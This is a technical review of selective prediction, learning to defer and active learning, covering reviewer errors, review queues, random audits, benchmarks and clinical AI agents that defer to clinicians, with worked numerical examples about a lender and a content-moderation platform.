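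Neither method is reliable under every distribution shift. Suppose that 90% of the accepted cases in the held-out set are salaried applicants, for whom the model's error rate is 1%, and 10% are self-employed, for whom it is 6%. Selective risk is then 1.5%, within a limit of 2%. If half of next year's accepted applicants are self-employed, selective risk rises to 3.5%, and the confidence scores may not show the change.

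When only the mix of cases has changed, the lender can reweight the held-out labels, as importance-weighted active learning does. Each self-employed applicant would get a weight of 5 and each salaried applicant a weight of 5/9. Weighted this way, 1,000 labels are about as informative as 360 unweighted ones. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves a bound for such estimates. Capping large weights makes the estimates steadier but generally biases them. If the lender has to estimate the weights too, the guarantee needs further conditions. Reweighting does not help in a recession, when applicants with the same forms as last year's default more often.

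A lender's records may not match its applicants even in a stable economy. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, point out that an applicant can default only if the lender grants the loan. Held-out labels from past loans therefore exclude everyone the lender refused.

### Adding the reviewer's errors

Chow's rule assumes that every review is equally good. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, describe a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. The model should not abstain on possible cases of this kind if the doctor is even worse at detecting them. Their method, learning to defer, minimises the loss of whoever decides each case, plus an optional penalty for each deferral. They prove that it reduces to ordinary abstention when the reviewer's loss is the same for every case.

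Let *e*(*x*) be the probability that the reviewer gets a case like *x* wrong. Deferring now costs *c* + *e*(*x*), so the model should defer when

$$1 - p_1(x) > c + e(x)$$

Suppose an error counts as a loss of 1 and a review as a loss of 0.10. If the model's risk of error on a case is 0.12, Chow's rule defers the case, because 0.12 is more than 0.10. But if the reviewer errs on 5% of such cases, deferring has an expected loss of 0.15, and the model should keep the case.

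The model keeps the case even though the reviewer is more accurate. On 100 such cases the model would make 12 errors and the reviewer five, but 100 reviews cost as much as ten errors and would prevent only seven. That comparison uses the lender's estimate that an error costs £200. If the lender also counted £200 of harm to the applicant, *c* would fall to 0.05, deferring would cost 0.10, and the case would go to the reviewer.

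Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that, when reviews are free, deferring whenever the reviewer is more likely than the model to be right gives the fewest errors. This holds even if the reviewer has information the model lacks. For the two applicants with identical forms, the system only needs to know how often a reviewer who can make telephone calls judges forms like these correctly, not what a call would reveal.

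Mozannar and Sontag show that applying the rule in stages can fail, where developers train the model first, train a second model to predict when the reviewer will be right, and then compare the two. In their example, the larger of two groups has a complicated boundary between classes, but the reviewer classifies it perfectly. A straight line would separate the classes in the smaller group. A straight-line model trained on everyone is likely to fit neither group. If developers train the model and the deferral rule together, the model can ignore the larger group, which goes to the reviewer, and fit the smaller one.

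This arrangement requires an expert with time for at least half the cases. Leitão and colleagues also object that a model specialised in this way cannot give the reviewer a useful score on the deferred cases, and that nothing else in the system can decide those cases well if the reviewers become unavailable.

### Why the best rule is hard to find

Finding the best pair of model and deferral rule is NP-hard even when both are straight lines, according to a 2023 proof that Muric and Minton (2026) cite in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*. This means no known method solves every such problem in a reasonable time. Part of the difficulty is that the number of errors jumps when a boundary crosses a case and otherwise stays flat, so small adjustments don't show which direction would reduce errors.

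Developers therefore minimise a smooth substitute. Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more possible answer. Let *q* be the probabilities that the system assigns to the ordinary answers and to deferral, *y* the right answer and *m* the reviewer's answer. The loss on one training case is

$$-\log q_y \;-\; \mathbf{1}[m = y]\, \log q_{\text{defer}}$$

The first term rewards the right answer, and the second rewards deferral on cases the reviewer got right. Suppose the model's top answer is right with probability 0.88 and the reviewer is right with probability 0.95. At the minimum, the model's answer gets a score of 0.88/1.95, or about 0.45, and deferral gets 0.95/1.95, or about 0.49, so the case goes to the reviewer.

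Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimising this loss over all possible functions recovers the best rule. Real training searches a limited class of functions, and Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) report a later finding that minimising the loss can then miss an error-free rule even when the class contains one. For systems with several reviewers, they construct substitute losses that avoid this flaw. Their guarantees are about the exact minimum of the substitute loss, which training a neural network may not reach.

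### Too few reviewers, and too little data about them

To learn *e*(*x*), developers need the reviewer's answers on training cases, and standard methods require an answer for every case. In the fraud detection example of Leitão and colleagues, analysts see perhaps 5% of purchases, mostly those the model was unsure about. Their answers on these purchases are little guide to how they would do on the rest. For the same reason, an organisation cannot use the records of an existing deferral system to train a better one.

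Estimates for individual reviewers are rough as well. When the model risk is 0.12 and the review cost is 0.10, deferring is better only if the reviewer's error rate is below 2%. A reviewer who gets two out of 40 such cases wrong has an observed error rate of 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 17%. Comparing team members on the same cases would require every member to review them, which divides the team's capacity by the number of members.

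*Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) gives each reviewer a separate cost, such as a weighted error plus a fixed fee, and the system picks the option with the lowest cost for each case. But, as Leitão and colleagues note, a reviewer who is better than everyone else at everything then gets every deferred case. Suppose one analyst errs on 2% of easy cases and 5% of hard ones, and a colleague errs on 4% and 25%. If there is one case of each kind and each analyst has time for only one, the stronger analyst should take the hard case, because the expected number of errors is then 0.09, compared with 0.27 if they swap.

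Muric and Minton's policy sends a case to a person if its score falls between two thresholds, which are set to keep the number of reviews within a budget. If the scores are calibrated and the reviewer is perfect, reviewing a case with score *p* prevents an average of min(*p*, 1 − *p*) errors, so the best use of the budget is to review the cases with scores closest to 0.5. In simulations of 10,000 cases each, with most scores near 0 or 1, extra reviews added little beyond a certain point. Their main formula counts only correct positives, so a system could maximise it by marking every case positive without any review. They also offer an alternative that avoids this problem, the total number of correct decisions.

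With imperfect reviewers, the cases closest to 0.5 are not always the ones to review. Consider three invented cases:

| Case | Model's risk | Reviewer's risk | Errors a review prevents, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

If there is time for one review, a confidence threshold sends case A to the reviewer, who barely improves on the model. Reviewing case B would bring five times as much improvement. With time for two reviews, the best choice is B and C, leaving the model to decide A, the case it is least sure of. An organisation can make the same choices by raising *c* until the number of deferrals fits the reviewers' time. At *c* = 0.10, only B goes to a reviewer. This works when all the cases are available at once, but when cases arrive over time, reviewers also have queues.

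More information can make a reviewer worth consulting. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, study systems that choose both who decides a case and what extra information that person or model receives. The system chooses before it sees the information, and paying for a source makes sense only if the expected reduction in error exceeds the fee. In the earlier case, the model's risk was 0.12 and deferring cost 0.15. Suppose the lender can buy a payroll record for 0.01 that lowers the reviewer's error rate from 5% to 0.5%. Deferring then costs 0.10 + 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.115, which is less than 0.12, so the case should go to the reviewer.

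Montreuil and colleagues also show that a natural way to train such a system, multiplying a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the information, can make it pick the wrong expert. Suppose the first expert carries a penalty of 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, while the second carries a penalty of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert with no extra information. But with one common loss function, the product gives the first expert a score of 0.60 and the second 0.40, where lower is better. The system therefore picks the second, because the first expert's score counts the 0.90 penalty even though nobody would choose the extra information. Their method avoids this error. It can also learn from records that contain only some of the sources, if the developers know how likely each source was to be included, but the estimates get noisier as the sources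 get rarer in the data.

### Averages over accepted cases

A bound on selective risk applies only to cases the model decides. Suppose a lender's model decides 9,000 of 10,000 applications with a selective risk of 2%, which makes 180 errors. If reviewers get 30% of the 1,000 deferred cases wrong, they add 300 more, and the error rate of the whole system is 4.8%. Learning to defer counts the reviewer's errors, but Madras and colleagues model the reviewer as a fixed function that training cannot change. A person who receives only difficult cases may do worse than expected from the training data.

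As with active learning, the bound allows errors to concentrate in one group. If 90 of the 180 were among 300 applicants from the same group, the model would be wrong about 30% of them and about 1% of everyone else. The lender can set a separate threshold for each group it names in advance, if it has the labels. Showing that selective risk is below 1% takes at least 299 accepted and labelled cases per group, so 20 groups would need almost 6,000 even if the model made no errors on them. Angelopoulos offers a correction that works for several overlapping groups and tests it on predictions of reoffending, grouped by race and sex. The correction aims to remove average over- and underprediction in each group rather than limit errors on accepted cases, and its bound is looser for smaller groups. For a single applicant, there are no past cases to count, and the outcome that would show whether the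 model was right comes after the decision, if at all.

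## What theory proves when one reviewer serves both purposes

A reviewer who decides a deferred case also produces a label, which an organisation can use to train its next model. *ASPEST* (2023) combines active learning and selective prediction to reduce the labelling people have to do, and assumes that they label correctly. In some noise-free problems, active learning and selective prediction send the same cases to a person. With noise, deferred cases may not supply the labels the model needs, so someone may have to review others as well.

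### Uncertainty that labels can and cannot remove

Researchers call uncertainty epistemic if more labels would remove it and aleatoric if they would not, as with the two identical loan forms. Suppose a lender starts to receive applications from people who work for delivery apps, and its archive contains almost none. The model might put their probability of default near 50%, but this uncertainty is epistemic because a few hundred labels would show how often such applicants repay.

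A delivery worker's application is worth labelling because the label improves decisions on later applicants. Labelling another pair of identical forms would not improve those decisions. But both kinds of application may be worth deferring, because a reviewer can telephone the applicants.

The model's confidence is 50% in both cases, so uncertainty sampling cannot tell them apart. Bayesian active learning with disagreement, or BALD, compares *M* plausible versions of the model. If version *m* gives case *x* a probability *p*ₘ(*x*), and *H* is the entropy, then

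$$\text{BALD}(x) = H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_m(x)\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m(x))$$

If every version gives an applicant with an identical twin a 50% chance of default, both terms are 1 bit and the score is 0. If half the versions give a delivery worker a 99% chance of default and the other half give 1%, the average is still 50%, but each version is nearly certain, so the score is 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 bits. Ober et al. (2024) observe in *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* that BatchBALD, a popular variant of this score for selecting cases in batches, can confuse the two kinds of uncertainty and perform worse as a result.

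### When both methods pick the same cases

*Active Learning via Perfect Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2012) proves a formal link between active learning and selective classification for problems in which some rule in the class fits every label. A perfect selective classifier answers only when it can infer the label with certainty from the labels it already has. It can do this by abstaining whenever the rules that fit all the labels so far disagree, which is exactly when the active learning algorithm CAL requests a label.

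This lets El-Yaniv and Wiener turn guarantees about abstention into guarantees about labelling. If the classifier abstains less and less as cases arrive, a learner that sees one case at a time asks for few labels. On the lender's scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the highest known defaulter and the lowest known repayer averages about 2/*t* after *t* applicants. If the true threshold is in the middle of the scale, the lender would defer about 18 of its first 10,000 applicants and decide the rest without error.

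For some problems, El-Yaniv and Wiener derive an exponential reduction in the number of labels needed, whichever rule in the class is correct. But Amin, DeSalvo and Rostamizadeh point out in *Learning with Labeling Induced Abstentions* (2021) that the guarantees require specific assumptions about the model and the distribution of cases. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv (2019) study the link between active learning and selective prediction for noisy problems.

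Réveillard, Proutiere and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*, apply a similar idea to services that answer customers' questions. They represent each question as a point in space and assume that the questions with a given answer fill a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The system answers a question only if it lies within the convex hull of questions to which the expert gave the same answer, and otherwise calls the expert. Under these assumptions it never gives a wrong answer, and the number of times it calls the expert over *T* questions grows no faster than (log *T*)ᵈ, where *d* is the number of dimensions. Leaving out constants, that is about 9 for 10,000 questions in one dimension and about 780 in three. Because language models represent text in far more dimensions, Réveillard and colleagues also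 offer a version that guesses more often and can be wrong.

Their bound requires questions to arrive independently from one fixed distribution. An adversary could keep submitting questions from the gap between the known regions, forcing the system either to call the expert nearly every time or to keep making errors at a steady rate. This might be a problem in fraud detection, where claimants can adjust what they submit.

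### Why deferred cases may not be enough

Amin and colleagues study systems in which the model does not decide the cases sent for labelling. In their example, a reviewer at a video site decides whether a video breaks the rules, and the decision also becomes training data. The system requests a label when *r*(*x*) = 1 and lets the model *h* decide when *r*(*x*) = 0. The aim is to minimise selective risk while deferring no more than a share ρ of cases.

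The labels come only from cases with *r*(*x*) = 1, while the selective risk depends only on cases with *r*(*x*) = 0. If a lender always defers the same tenth of applications, it can collect thousands of labels on that tenth and none on the rest. Without further assumptions, those labels could look the same whether the model was wrong on 1% or 10% of accepted cases.

Let η be the lowest selective risk that any available pair of model and deferral rule can attain within the limit ρ. Amin and colleagues ask for a learner whose selective risk approaches η about as fast as it would if every case came with a label. Specifically, the final pair must be within √(*d*η/*T*) of η after *T* cases, where *d* is the VC dimension, and the learner may miss the corresponding target in at most half of the rounds. They prove that for some distributions, any such learner must request on the order of

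$$(\rho + \eta)\,T$$

labels. Take the invented lender from earlier, which defers 10% of 10,000 applications, and suppose that its selective risk of 4.4% is the best attainable. Ignoring constants, it needs (0.10 + 0.044) × 10,000 = 1,440 requests instead of 1,000. The constants could make the real number higher or lower, so the 440 is not a forecast. But Amin and colleagues conclude that no learner can reach this speed if it only ever requests labels within the limit ρ. The lender has to send reviewers some cases that its deferral rule would leave to the model.

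The proof uses a distribution in which a share ρ of cases have random labels, like the applicants with identical forms. Reviewers should take these cases because the model can only guess, but their labels don't improve the model. Learning to decide the remaining cases requires on the order of η*T* more labels. The theorem requires η to be at most 25%, ρ at most 50%, *T* to be large enough, and deferral rules flexible enough to pick out some cases while leaving others. On a more favorable distribution, labels from deferred cases might help the model considerably with accepted ones. If η is zero, the extra term disappears, which fits the noise-free result of El-Yaniv and Wiener.

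Amin and colleagues also give an algorithm that comes close to the bound. It exceeds the deferral limit during training but returns a pair that stays within the limit. A case goes to a reviewer if the current deferral rule selects it or if a weighted coin flip does. The flip is more likely to select cases on which the remaining candidate pairs have different losses, and importance weighting corrects for this uneven sampling. Ignoring logarithms, the algorithm makes at most on the order of (θη + ρ)*T* + θ√*T* requests, where θ is a version of the disagreement coefficient. If θ were 2, the lender's 440 extra requests would become 880, before counting the smaller term.

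The algorithm is too slow for large classes of rules, so they tested a simpler one, without the guarantee, on ten public datasets. It requested labels for 20% of 20,000 cases and sent no extra ones. They compared deferring the least confident cases with a mixed rule that also used a second model's predictions of where the first would be wrong. The mixed rule had the lower selective risk on eight datasets, and on one of them the risk was 0.7% instead of 2.4%. It did worse on HIGGS, where most errors were already among the least confident cases. The benefit therefore seems to depend on how many confident errors the model makes.

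### When reviews have to wait

Learning-to-defer theory usually treats review as immediate. On a large platform, deferred posts wait in a queue, and each one delays others. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites figures from Facebook for spring 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts per reviewer each month.

In their model, the system sees only a post's type, such as features of its text, when the post arrives. It keeps or removes the post at once and decides whether to add it to the review queue. Whenever reviewers are free, it also chooses which post they see next. A reviewer discovers the post's true harm, which is negative for a harmless post, and reverses the system's decision if it was wrong. The reviewer's answer also becomes training data. A mistake causes a loss in every period until a reviewer corrects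 it or people stop viewing the post.

Platforms commonly set two fixed thresholds on expected harm and review whatever falls between them. Lykouris and Weng give two reasons why this wastes reviewers' time. One is that the average harm of a type says little about how much a review would help. Consider two invented types:

| Type | Harm of individual posts | Average harm | Best decision without review | Expected loss per period |
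|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | half +0.1, half −0.1 | 0 | either | 0.05 |
| B | 80% +5, 20% −5 | 3 | remove | 1 |

Thresholds placed around zero would send type A to reviewers, although a review of type B prevents 20 times as much loss. Fixed thresholds also don't adjust to workload. On a busy day they can send more posts to review than people can clear, and on a quiet day reviewers may sit idle while the system misclassifies posts just outside the thresholds.

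Sending everything to reviewers does not solve the problem. Suppose one post arrives per period, reviewers clear one every two periods on average, and people view each post for 100 periods. The queue grows by about one post every two periods. After 100 periods it contains about 50 posts, so the next post will wait about 100 periods, by which time nobody is viewing it. From then on, first-come-first-served reviews arrive too late to help, even though the reviewers never stop working. (This isn't quite permanent human review, because the system's decision takes effect while the post waits.)

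Lykouris and Weng instead raise the bar for review as the queue grows. Let *r* be the expected loss per period from leaving a post of a given type unreviewed, ℓ the number of periods people view it and *Q* the number of posts of that type already waiting. Their rule adds the post to the queue if

$$\beta\, r\, \ell \ge Q$$

where β controls how readily the system asks for reviews. In the example, with *r* = 1 and their suggested β of 1/√100 = 0.1, the system admits a post only while ten or fewer are waiting, and the post then waits roughly 20 periods. They prove that with fixed arrival rates and staffing, the average loss above an idealised benchmark grows with the square root of the longest viewing time. For the policies that review everything or nothing, it can grow in direct proportion to that time.

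This rule requires *r*, which the platform may have to learn from the reviews. A standard approach in online learning is to be optimistic, which here means using the highest plausible value of *r* given the data. Reviews of an unfamiliar type should then either prevent losses or show that the estimate was too high.

But a post can join the queue and still never reach a reviewer. In an example by Lykouris and Weng, half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful. The system already has the rate for text posts but has no labels for videos. Videos have much shorter viewing times and start to arrive after text posts have filled the queue. The scheduler serves the longer queue first, which is always the text queue, so with high probability no reviewer ever sees a video. Without any labels, the system estimates the average harm of videos as zero and keeps them all on the platform.

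Reviewing a text post corrects at most that post, because text posts are already known to be evenly split. A few video labels would show that the system should remove videos by default, which prevents losses on all later videos. Lykouris and Weng therefore add a second queue for posts whose labels could change how the system classifies their type. Reviewers take posts from this queue first, but it holds only one post at a time so that labelling does not use up their time. Lykouris and Weng reject reserving a fixed share of reviewers for labelling because it cannot adapt to changes in the number of posts.

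These results assume that reviewers always identify the true harm. The model also has reviewers label and enforce in the same step, and Lykouris and Weng leave open whether separating the tasks would work better.

### Outcomes nobody observes

A content reviewer can inspect a post after the system removes it, but a lender sees repayment only on loans it grants. If a reviewer refuses a deferred applicant, the lender has the reviewer's opinion but never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. A model trained on such opinions learns to imitate the reviewer, including the reviewer's mistakes.

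Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Suppose reviewers approve 600 of 1,000 deferred applicants, and 60 of those approved default, a rate of 10%. If the lender had approved all 1,000, the default rate could have been anywhere from 6%, if all 400 refused applicants had repaid, to 46%, if none had. Narrowing this range requires assumptions about how the refused applicants differ from the approved ones.

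So the lender and the video site lack labels for different kinds of cases. The lender lacks them for loans that the model or a reviewer refuses, because there are no repayments to observe. When the model approves a loan by itself, the borrower's repayments eventually supply a label without any reviewer.

Reviewers can also decline to obtain a label that the model's developers want. Gao, Yin and Saar-Tsechansky, in *SEL-BALD* (2024), describe a doctor who rejects a biopsy because it goes against medical practice, and an insurance investigator who turns down a case in a remote location. An active learner that doesn't account for such refusals can waste most of its budget, because a reviewer has to examine a case before declining it.

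Gao and colleagues multiply a case's BALD score by the estimated probability *e*(*x*) that a reviewer will agree to label it. A case with a score of 0.3 and an 80% chance of a label (0.24) therefore ranks above one with a score of 0.9 and a 5% chance (0.045). Because *e*(*x*) is estimated from past decisions, an early estimate that is too low may lead the system to stop asking about cases reviewers would have labelled. Their fuller method therefore uses an optimistic value of *e*(*x*) and adds a bonus for cases that would reveal more about when reviewers decline.

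They tested these rules on artificial data with simulated reviewers. Examining a case cost 1, labelling it cost another 5, and the total budget was 450:

| Query rule | Share of budget spent on examining | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 91% | 78% |
| BALD | 95% | 55% |
| BALD × estimated *e*(*x*) | 39% | 76% |
| Optimistic *e*(*x*), plus bonus | 53% | 99% |

Plain BALD obtained only about five labels because it kept choosing cases that reviewers declined. Multiplying the BALD score by the estimated *e*(*x*) obtained about 55 labels, but many were uninformative. The fuller method obtained about 42 labels and got nearly every test case right.

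The test left out cases that reviewers would never label. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a model can perform arbitrarily on these. They also treat all reviewers as one person with a single pattern of declining to label cases. They caution that their method may not suit decisions such as organ transplants, where choosing whom to prioritise raises questions of fairness.

### Random audits

A random audit supplies the labels on accepted cases that deferral does not. People check *n* accepted cases, each equally likely to be picked. If they find no errors, the upper bound *b* that Geifman and El-Yaniv calculate from held-out labels becomes, at 95% confidence,

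$$b = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 cases without an error support a limit of about 1%, and a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000.

The invented lender's model is wrong on 4.4% of accepted cases, so an audit of 300 of them would find about 13 errors, and the upper bound on the error rate would be about 7%. The audit would add 300 cases to the 1,000 that reviewers already decide in each batch.

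Most audited cases confirm what the model predicted, so random checking is a slow way to collect useful training labels. But it finds errors that a query rule based on uncertainty would miss. In the earlier example, group B made up 10% of applicants, and the model wrongly predicted that they would default. Uncertainty sampling never selected any of them, but a random check of 300 applicants would include about 30. If developers then train on these cases, they need a fresh sample to measure the new model's selective risk.

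The 3/*n* rule assumes that auditors notice every error. If they notice only 80%, finding none in *n* cases gives a bound of 3.75/*n*, or 1.25% for 300 cases. The rule also assumes that auditors have a right answer to check against. To get one for loans the model refuses, the lender would have to grant a random sample of them and see who repays. Otherwise the audit measures only how often the auditor disagrees with the model.

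## Benchmark experiments with simulated reviewers

To compare these designs on real data without hiring reviewers, researchers usually take a dataset that people have already labelled, hide the labels, and reveal each one only when the query rule selects that example. Each stored label serves as the answer of a reviewer who is always right. The run ends when the system has used a fixed number of labels, called its budget.

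A simulated reviewer gives every query rule the same answer to the same question, so any difference in results comes from the rule or from chance. Researchers can repeat the run to tell which. They cannot learn from these experiments how a person would have answered.

Kath, Gouvêa and Sonntag (2026), in *The Speed-up Factor*, searched eight years of papers on active learning, mostly from six large AI conferences. Of the 306 papers that tested a query rule, 280 introduced a new one, and 65 did not compare it with random sampling. McEwen, Zhang and Stowell (2026), in *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring*, reviewed 164 studies, many of them on recognising species from sound recordings and camera-trap images. Most of the studies relied on stored labels, and few tried active learning in real monitoring work.

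### How much it helps to choose the labels

*The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning* (Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi, 2025) compared active learning with two other ways of coping with few labels. Data augmentation adds altered versions of the labelled examples, such as blends of two pictures. Semi-supervised learning draws on data outside the labelled set, in this study by either training first on unlabelled pictures or starting from a network already trained on ImageNet.

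The experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small pictures in 10 and 100 categories, and a set of 60,000 larger photographs of scenes such as bridges and restaurants. The learner received 500 labels per round, up to a total of 10,000 for CIFAR-10, 30,000 for CIFAR-100 and 20,000 for the scene photographs. Every experiment was repeated 20 times, and the model's accuracy was averaged over all rounds.

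Active learning alone raised this average by 1 to 4% over random sampling. Augmentation and semi-supervised learning raised it by up to 60% when the examples to label were chosen at random. These are relative gains, so a 4% gain takes an accuracy of 50% to 52%. The comparison slightly favors semi-supervised learning because it doesn't count the ImageNet labels used for pretraining. A hospital with unusual scans may not find a pretrained network that suits them.

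Werner and colleagues then added active learning to the best combination of the other techniques for each dataset. Margin sampling and two other, more elaborate rules still beat random sampling slightly on all three datasets, but none was clearly the best. Rules that only spread the labels across the pool did not beat random sampling consistently. Active learning also took more computing, because it required training 20, 60 and 40 models for the three datasets, whereas random sampling needs one per dataset.

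A small lift in accuracy can still go with a large saving in labels. Kath and colleagues measure the saving directly. Their speed-up factor *S* is the number of labels a query rule needs to reach some accuracy, divided by the number random sampling needs. They fit a curve to the results of each method, for example

$$\hat p(x) = a_\infty\left(1 - e^{\,a_0 - x/b}\right)$$

where *x* is the number of labels added to the seed, *a*∞ is the accuracy at which the curve levels off and *a*₀ sets its starting point. Only *b* differs between methods, so *S* is the query rule's *b* divided by random sampling's.

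Suppose that *a*∞ is 0.9, *a*₀ is −0.2, and *b* is 600 for random sampling and 300 for the query rule. Then *S* is 0.5, and the rule needs half as many labels for any given accuracy. But averaged over the first 6,600 labels, accuracy is 83.3% with random sampling and 86.7% with the rule, a lift of only 4%. Both curves are almost flat by then, and further rounds would shrink the lift. So a lender cannot infer its label savings from the 1 to 4% lift that Werner and colleagues measured.

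The speed-up factor assumes the same ratio at every level of accuracy, which cannot hold at the ends because all methods start from the same seed and finish with the same fully labelled pool. In tests with seven query rules on four datasets, Kath and colleagues found the assumption reasonable between those ends, and *S* depended less on the number of rounds than earlier measures did.

Random selection sometimes beats the query rules used in active learning. In *An Active Learning Framework for Data-Efficient, Human-in-the-Loop Enzyme Function Prediction*, Babjac and Hoarfrost (2026) trained two kinds of model to predict an enzyme's function from its sequence. With one model, random selection scored higher than every query rule on two of the four test sets. With the other, it scored lower than least-confidence sampling on all four, but far higher than query by committee on one of them, with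 an F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) of 0.32 against 0.09.

These scores are weak evidence about saving labels, though. The learners added 6,000 sequences per round and had used the whole training set of about 185,000 by round 31. Training with the first model stopped between rounds 59 and 81 on average. Every method had normally seen all the labels by then, so differences in score mostly reflect the order in which the methods received them.

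Benchmarks also supply a labelled test set that doesn't count against the budget. An organisation has to pay for its own test set, and McEwen and colleagues point out that it cannot reuse the labels from cases its query rule selected. Uncertainty sampling collects borderline cases, so an error rate measured on them is too high. The 299 error-free cases needed to show a selective risk below 1% would use more than half of a 500-label budget.

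### Labelling and abstaining together

*ASPEST* contains an early direct comparison of active learning, selective prediction and a combination of the two. It starts with a small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network was 99.4% accurate on MNIST but only 24.7% on SVHN, a set of 26,032 photographs of house numbers. The target was 90% accuracy on accepted images.

Selective prediction alone reached a coverage of about 0.1%. The network classified so few images correctly that even confidence scores that ranked every error last could have raised coverage only to 27%. Active learning with 1,000 labels and margin sampling brought accuracy to 82%, still below the accuracy target if the model answered every time. Combining the two methods met the target with 94.91% coverage. People would handle the other 5.09%, about 1,325 images, including the 1,000 they labelled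 for training.

The jump from 0.1% to 94.91% makes the choice of labels look more important than it was. Further results from the same experiment separate the ingredients. Here coverage is the share of the images nobody had labelled, again at 90% accuracy:

| Choice of labels | Model | Coverage, 100 labels | Coverage, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | one network | 0% | 76% |
| Margin | one network | 0% | 82% |
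| Random | average of five | 25% | 84% |
| Margin | average of five | 22% | 93% |
| Margin | average of five at several stages of training, plus self-training | 52% | 99% |

Averaging five networks trained on 1,000 random labels already reaches 84%. With 100 labels, margin sampling was no better than random sampling. Gains on other data were smaller. On Amazon reviews, with 500 labels and a target of 80%, five networks trained on random labels reached 34% coverage, and the full method raised this to 38%.

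All these figures are also best cases, because the experimenters picked each threshold using the labels for the whole test set. An organisation that sets its threshold from held-out labels would probably have to accept lower coverage.

Margin sampling reached 0% coverage with 100 labels and one network because the network can be overconfident on images far from its decision boundary. Training on a few borderline images moves the boundary to fit them. The network's confidence grows with distance from the boundary, and there are no new labels far away to correct it, so images it gets wrong there can end up with the highest possible confidence. *ASPEST* reports a ratio for such errors of 13% with margin sampling and 37% with entropy sampling. No threshold can remove an error with a confidence of 1, so if more than a tenth of the most confident answers are wrong, a 90% accuracy target cannot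 be met at any coverage.

Spreading the labels across the pool brought the ratio down to 0.04%, but the network was only 33% accurate, compared with 58% for margin sampling. The full method keeps margin sampling and averages predictions from several stages of training, which makes them less extreme. It then trains the networks further on their own averaged probabilities for images where the top probability is at least 90%. For example, if an image has an average probability of 92% of being a 7, the networks train on that probability instead of treating the image as a certain 7. The full method reached 72% accuracy and a ratio of 0.1%.

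Later theoretical work also combines the two designs. *Interactive Machine Learning* gives an efficient algorithm that needs exponentially fewer labels than passive learning, even with noise, if it may abstain for a penalty slightly below that of a random guess. It abstains only on cases whose labels are nearly random, so it avoids using its limited labels on noise.

### Abstaining when the cases change

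House numbers are an example of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the possible answers stay the same. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) notes that most work on abstention assumes no shift, and that the few exceptions had mostly studied other kinds of shift. It treats abstention as a statistical test that compares how likely a case's score would be if the model were right with how likely it would be if the model were wrong. On image and language benchmarks with covariate shift, selection rules based on this test outperformed existing ones. These rules still only rank cases for one model, and no ranking could have fixed the digit network, which was wrong on three quarters of the house numbers.

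A shift can also affect only some of the people a model classifies. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) found on five image and text datasets that abstention can raise average accuracy while widening the accuracy gap between groups. For some groups, accuracy fell as the model abstained more.

This happens when a model relies on a pattern that holds for most people but not for a minority, so that its errors on the minority are confident. With invented numbers:

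| Group | Cases | Errors | Accuracy | Accepted | Errors on accepted | Accuracy on accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1,000 | 100 | 90% | 800 | 24 | 97% |
| Minority | 100 | 60 | 40% | 70 | 50 | 29% |
| Both | 1,100 | 160 | 85% | 870 | 74 | 91% |

In the minority, 50 of the 60 errors pass the threshold but only 20 of the 40 right answers do, so the model mostly defers people it would have judged correctly. An organisation that looks only at the last row sees selective risk fall from 15% to 9%. Raising the threshold would not help the minority, because the model would defer that group's errors last. The remedy is a better model for that group. Jones and colleagues found that abstention helped every group once the model was about equally accurate on all of them.

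Active learning might produce such a model if the query rule finds examples from the minority subpopulation. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) aims to choose which examples to label so that the model still works when a subpopulation that was rare in the pool becomes common.

### AI agents that pass cases to a clinician

A language model can abstain by answering that a question has no definite answer. This can be the correct answer, and the AbstentionBench benchmark tests for it. It is easy to confuse with another kind of abstention, in which someone else decides that the model's answer needs checking. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies this second kind in AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out a task in several steps.

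One experiment tested 16 agents on 750 clinical audits. In one kind of audit, the agent had to search a patient's record and determine whether acute kidney injury developed within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent could answer yes, no, or one of two forms of "indeterminate", which was the right answer in 150 cases. It also stated its confidence as a percentage. If its confidence was below a threshold, the case would go to a clinician.

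No clinician took part. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that review would give the right answer 90% of the time. If *c* is coverage, *a* the accuracy on accepted cases and *a*ₕ the reviewer's accuracy, the share of cases the whole system gets right is

$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,a_h$$

The experiments used half of the cases to choose each agent's threshold and the other half to test it. An agent qualified if the lower 95% confidence limit for *R* was at least 76%. To allow for luck, thresholds had to exceed the target by five percentage points in the first half. Across a range of targets, 95% of the resulting systems qualified, compared with 46% without this margin.

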